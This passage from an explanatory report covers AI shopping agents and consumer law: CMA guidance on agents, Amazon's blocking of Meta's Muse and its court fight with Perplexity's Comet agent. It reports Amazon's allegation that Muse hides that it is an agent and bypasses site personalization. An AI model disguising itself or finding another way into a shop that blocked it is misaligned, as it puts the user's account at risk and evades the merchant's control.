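The commission also accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of locking the accounts of customers who had disputed charges with their card companies, and its 2023 order against Epic forbids this. The same practice would hurt an assistant's user even more, because they could lose their conversations and saved work for disputing one hotel booking.

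### Guidance from the UK regulator

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's advice, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed it. In one of its examples, a service that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals must give results that are accurate, match the customer's criteria and disclose how much of the market it searched. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

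The CMA's deal-finding service resembles a shopping assistant that ranks hotels. By the same logic, a company whose assistant invents a refund deadline couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the model. But the guidance is for businesses dealing with their customers, and doesn't cover how to divide a loss between a hotel and the maker of the guest's assistant.

According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the CMA also recommends safeguards that include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, robust audit logs, and clear processes for resolving complaints. These match what a user needs after a wrong booking, but the recommendation to keep logs doesn't give the user a right to a copy.

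### Shops that refuse agents

A user's approval doesn't oblige a shop to accept their assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

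Amazon argues that outside shopping services should operate openly and let businesses decide whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps. It says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalization on Amazon's pages. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Meta also says Muse asks users before sensitive actions, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon says its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

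Amazon has been making similar arguments in court since November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon", MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported. Her order would have barred the agent from Amazon's site.

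The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, and the user's computer then contacts Amazon. The court therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop directly.

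The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), and found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Perplexity says the dispute is about users' right to choose their own AI. It also argues that Amazon wants to block agents because they "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported.

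Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, around 1 December, a judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court's decision was only about a temporary order.

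The August ruling also leaves shops free to control access through their contracts. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes comments by Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law. Goldman quotes a footnote under which Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and asks whether Amazon could now pursue users. Even without a lawsuit, a shop could close the account of a customer who sends a banned agent.

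The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's agent could create another problem for shoppers. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" under the anti-hacking law. US credit card law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use by another person. If a court applied the same reasoning to credit card law, a bank might argue that the user made the charge themselves with a faulty tool. The Ninth Circuit expressly limited its decision to computer access, so this is only a possibility.

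Amazon has an interest in keeping shoppers where they see its ads, and a complete ban on agents makes its prices harder to compare. But its demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable. The merchant of record handles the refunds and chargebacks when an agent makes a mistake, and a shop can't investigate the mistake properly if the order looks as though a person placed it.

If a shop blocks the assistant, the assistant shouldn't disguise itself or look for another way in, because that puts the user's account at risk. It should tell the user that it couldn't search that shop and give them a link to check the price themselves. The same applies to returns, so someone who bought a lamp on Amazon through Muse before the block may now have to log in and send it back themselves.
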